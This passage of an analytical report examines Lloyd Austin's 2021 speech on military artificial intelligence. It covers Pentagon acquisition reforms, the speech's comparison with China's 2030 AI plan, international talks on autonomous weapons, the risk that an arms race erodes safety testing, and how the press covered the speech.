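The change in how the department uses AI is clearer. In 2021 the JAIC offered a platform for software developers. By May 2026 the CDAO had launched GenAI.mil, which gives the department's personnel access to generative AI, beginning with Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified work. Another of its seven projects, Agent Network, is meant to add AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence, to command-and-control systems such as Maven. This is close to what Austin wanted from Joint All-Domain Command and Control, though the software is now far more capable.

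### Slow buying and scarce talent

The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, Austin's answer to the "valley of death", lasted about four years. It identified needs that several commands and services shared, found technology that was nearly ready and tested it in experiments. Congress repeatedly cut its budget. Lawmakers said it duplicated other programmes and did not get technology to the troops fast enough, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon officials tout rapid experimentation at courtyard showcase* (2025).

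The department ended the reserve as a separate programme in its budget for fiscal 2026. Alexander Lovett, the official in charge of prototyping, said that it had been "institutionalized" and that the department now worked this way routinely. But according to the budget documents quoted in *Pentagon terminates RDER program, military services assuming responsibility in FY-25* (Maher, 2025), the cut would reduce "redundancy", which was one of Congress's complaints.

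The reserve did have some successes. Vanilla, a drone that can stay in the air for long periods, graduated from it in 2024. By July 2025 three commands were assessing it, and its maker planned to increase production from one a month to four.

Austin's other complaints proved harder to act on. In June 2023 the GAO found that the Pentagon still needed department-wide guidance on buying AI. In a separate review of the AI workforce, the GAO advised the department to align its personnel plan with its other strategies. The auditors cited the commission's warning that a shortage of AI talent was among the greatest obstacles to being ready by 2025.

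Austin's successors have described the department's problems in much the same way. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, transcribed by the Department of Defense, Hegseth called the old way of developing weapons "archaic" and compared it to a conveyor belt. That May, Michael (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that the department had to leave behind its "20th-century bureaucracy". Austin has also continued to criticize slow procurement since his four years as secretary ended in January 2025. Washington Technology's *Defense industry must embrace speed and innovation, Austin says* (2025) reported that he described it as a danger to defence investors that October.

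## The comparison with China and how the speech was received

China served two purposes in Austin's speech. It was the reason to adopt AI quickly, and it was the example of how not to use it. Lopez quotes the comparison most fully, and it has four steps:

1. China is the pacing challenge in AI, as in many other fields.
2. Its leaders intend to be "globally dominant in AI by the year 2030".
3. Beijing "already talks about" using AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.
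4. The United States will "compete to win" but will do it "the right way", without cutting corners on safety, security or ethics.

### The 2030 goal

The 2030 date comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies by 2025. By 2030 China was to reach "world-leading levels" in theory, technology and applications, and to be "the world's primary AI innovation center".

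Austin gave the correct date for China's goal and only slightly overstated the goal itself. "Dominant" is stronger than the State Council's "world-leading", but the State Council also wanted China to be the primary centre, which only one country can be, and wrote of occupying the "commanding heights" of the technology.

Austin's summary is more misleading about what the plan covers. Most of the plan concerns the economy and public services, including factories, farms, hospitals, courts and care for the elderly, but the 2030 goal sounds military coming from a defense secretary. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and related industries more than 10 trillion. A short section on "military-civilian integration" also calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defense equipment.

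The State Council also wrote that China still lagged behind developed countries overall and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The 2030 goal was therefore to catch up as well as to lead, which Austin left out of his one-sentence version. Esper had used the same date in much the same way, according to the Department of Defense's text of his remarks.

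### Talking about AI and using it

Austin said that Beijing "talks about" the three uses, but The Register reported him as saying that China was already using AI for all three.

The Register's version of the surveillance claim was true, even though Austin had not said it. At the same summit, Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, said that China's video surveillance network, Skynet, and other programmes combined hundreds of millions of cameras with software that recognises people by their faces and the way they walk. He added that none of it "operates seamlessly". China's State Council had openly planned for such tools in 2017. It wanted video analysis and biometric identification for the police, and it wrote that AI could help maintain social stability by tracking the public's "psychological changes".

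The public evidence on China's AI weapons mostly concerned their development. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reported that the Chinese air force was organising a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. China's military was also working on AI for electronic warfare and for advising commanders. By 2011, its dictionary of military terms had defined an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. Kania also mentioned China's offensive cyber forces, but did not say that they used AI.

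Austin's cautious verb was therefore about right for weapons but too weak for surveillance. He spoke more strongly in December 2021. According to the Department of Defense, he told the Reagan National Defense Forum in California that Beijing was misusing technology at home and exporting the tools of autocracy.

### Values and capabilities

The three uses on Austin's list do not all support his contrast between the two countries. Mass surveillance of a country's own population reflects its values, and the two countries differed greatly on this in 2021. Cyberattacks and autonomous weapons are capabilities, and the United States was interested in both, as Austin's speech in Hawaii and the directive on autonomous weapons show. China's interest in such weapons shows that it is a serious rival, but not that it would use them less scrupulously than the United States, and the published quotations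 from Austin's speech contain no evidence on that point.

Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, similarly mixed the two ideas. Federal News Network quotes him as saying at the summit that the AI competition is at its core "a values competition" and not primarily about national defence. Three months earlier, he had begun a Pentagon briefing with capabilities. In Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Work says that China was severely threatening American technical predominance, for the first time since the Second World War. Both statements may be true, but the United States could keep its technical lead and still fail on values if it did so by using AI in ways it had condemned.

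The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic makes Austin's contrast with China harder to draw. The dispute concerned safeguards on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which are close to two of the three uses that Austin attributed to Beijing. The Pentagon's objection to the safeguards does not mean it planned either use, and American law limits domestic surveillance in ways that Chinese law does not. But Austin had presented restraint as the military's own choice, and his successor objected when a supplier asked for it in writing.

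### What China had said about autonomous weapons

By the time of the speech, China had called for stricter limits on autonomous weapons than the United States had, at least in its official statements. The main forum for debating such limits is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2016 China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, like the existing one on blinding lasers. In April 2018 its delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban should cover only their use. The United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain rejected a ban.

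China's offer to support a ban on autonomous weapons was less significant than it seemed. China's air force announced its drone-swarm contest on the same day, and the country's position paper that month defined an autonomous weapon so narrowly that hardly any weapon would qualify. The weapon had to be lethal, act without any human control during its whole task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of the target, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Kania points out that a weapon with an off switch would fall outside the definition. So would any American weapon that met the Pentagon's principle of governability. Both countries could therefore have accepted the ban without giving up a weapon they were likely to want.

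Kania suspected that China wanted to put pressure on democracies, whose citizens care more about the issue, while keeping its own options open. She also doubted that China's military would deploy fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders prize central control and are reluctant to trust even their own officers with much independence. If she is right, China has a motive largely unrelated to ethics for keeping AI weapons under control.

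Five months after Austin's speech, China submitted a position paper on military AI to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. Xinhua (2021), the state news agency, reported that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called the paper the country's first proposal for regulating military AI. According to SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, Li said that great powers especially should "exercise restraint" and that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". The following year, in a working paper for the same talks, China (2022) wrote that countries should balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense development", a reservation that would also fit the Pentagon's position.

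### The other speakers

Austin's colleagues described the contrast with China with more history and detail. Sullivan divided the digital revolution into three waves. In the first, Americans assumed the internet would favour democracy. In the second, authoritarian governments learned to censor and monitor it. He hoped democracies could produce a third, in which technology worked for them again. He repeated the argument at a successor summit in September 2022.

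Sullivan put part of the blame on the United States, saying it had treated its lead as permanent. In 1990 it had more than 35% of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity, and that share had since fallen by two-thirds. China was producing four times as many graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the United States, but about nine in ten foreign students who earned AI doctorates in the United States then took jobs there. Sullivan praised the Pentagon's ethical principles, joking that the department could always be relied on to have five words that fit nicely. He called for public investment, protection of American technology, and alliances.

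Senator Mark Warner said that in many areas Chinese companies were launching products before all their Western competitors, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He also warned that China was offering other authoritarian governments the means to monitor dissidents, and that it hoped to impose its values on the next generation of digital infrastructure.

Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said that condemning "techno-authoritarianism" was not enough, and that democracies had to offer a better model and deliver it. According to Peterson, Blinken planned to build that model through many small agreements on technical standards, supply chains and export controls. Blinken also wanted the world to agree on how to use new technology responsibly in national defence, as it had for conventional and nuclear weapons, to prevent escalation and accidents. Such an agreement would have to include China,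 and the reports of Austin's speech do not mention a similar proposal.

### Whether a race weakens safety

In a race, each side has a reason to cut short its legal and ethical evaluations, because it fears the other will field a system first and it cannot see how carefully the other is testing. Caution puts only the careful side at a disadvantage, but a failure could hurt both, for example if software mistook an exercise for an attack. Similar pressure would continue in combat. Breaking Defense wrote that one of the hardest problems with AI weapons is the temptation to accept their speed as an advantage "regardless of the consequences".

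Countries in a race can also cite their rivals' plans as a reason to speed up their own. In 2017 China's State Council justified its AI plan partly by noting that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy, so China had to "seize the strategic initiative". Four years later Austin cited China's goal as a reason for the United States to move urgently.

The reply is that slowing down would not stop military AI and would let others decide how countries use it. Eric Schmidt, the commission's chair, made a similar argument to the Senate Armed Services Committee that February, saying that technological leadership would let the United States set standards for responsible use (Schmidt, 2021). At the summit, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that "we cannot let China write the rules of the road around AI", according to NTD's *US and European Leaders Warn About China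 Setting Standards on AI*. Blinken wanted America and its partners to remain the world's "standard setters", according to the VOA editorial *Democracies Must Shape the Strategic Technology Landscape*.

This reply is convincing for civilian technology but less so for weapons. A government that buys a Chinese surveillance network also gets the assumptions built into it, so it matters who sells the most. But even if American weapons are better, China's military will not adopt American testing standards as a result, and it may well decide that it has to field its own weapons sooner.

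A country that is well ahead in military AI has time to test its systems more, but its leaders will use that time only if they believe they are ahead. American officials in 2021 mostly described a shrinking lead, and by January 2026 Hegseth was putting speed first (The Washington Times, 2026).

The value of a lead in AI is uncertain. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, said that experts held vastly different views of where AI was going. Some thought the "last-mile work" of applying existing capabilities would matter most. If they were right, a few months' lead in the technology would matter less than applying it well.

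### Norms among allies and beyond

Austin's own answer to the problem of norms was to work with allies and partners. The AI Partnership for Defense had a practical advantage because its 15 allied and partner countries were the ones most likely to fight alongside American troops, who would also be at risk if an ally's targeting software were unreliable.

The State Department took the effort further with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration is a statement of good practice, not a treaty. Clark, in *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*, reported that a few months later Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of policy on emerging capabilities, stressed the American commitment to leading the international discussion.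 By late October 2024 almost 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration, according to a speech by Kathleen Hicks reported in *Deputy Defense Secretary highlights DOD's commitment to responsible AI use* (Olay, 2024). Hicks said that American values "set us apart from our strategic competitors".

That is a respectable number, and much larger than Austin's 15. But Hicks's remark also suggests that agreement among countries that already share values does little about the race, because the pressure to cut corners comes from the country outside the agreement.

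The talks in Geneva include America's rivals, and there the American record is weaker. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako describes a UN General Assembly committee vote on 6 November 2025 on a resolution urging work towards a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The resolution won 156 votes. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Mako also criticizes China's position, writing that China would still ban a weapon only if it had all five features, and that it supports a treaty only "when conditions are ripe".

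More than five years after Austin spoke of advancing global norms, there was still no treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's next review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without starting negotiations on one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. Countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

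### How the press and others received the speech

Journalists covering the speech had much the same quotations to work with, and chose different ones for the top of the story:

- Ethics came first for Breaking Defense, for the department's own news service and for UPI, where Adamczyk wrote the story.
- Military.com led with the promise to fix or switch off misbehaving systems.
- FedScoop and Inside Defense, which both write for people who follow the Pentagon's business, led with the $1.5 billion.
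- Federal News Network, whose readers include many government employees, led with careers and training.
- VOA and The Register led with the race against China.

The choice of lead affected what readers would think Austin had said. Someone who read only FedScoop would have learned of a budget commitment, with ethics mentioned only in the words "done responsibly". EurAsian Times' *US Falling Behind China In Artificial Intelligence* went furthest from his reported words. Austin had said that the United States needed to move faster, but none of the published quotations has him saying that it was already behind. In South Korea, Kim's *US Says "Democracy Is Under Threat" at New Technology Meeting* presented the whole summit as a meeting to contain China and gave Blinken the leading role.

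Most of the coverage was factual reporting, much of it in the trade press, and there was little argument about the speech afterwards. Chinese officials and state media do not appear to have answered it. Nothing suggests that Li meant his call for restraint that December as a reply, though it would have been a fitting one. Campaigners against autonomous weapons do not seem to have responded either, and scholars have apparently paid the speech little attention. The closest thing to criticism was Losey's story for Military.com, which reported the lack of specific rules for weapons alongside Austin's promises and mentioned the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch and other groups launched in 2012.
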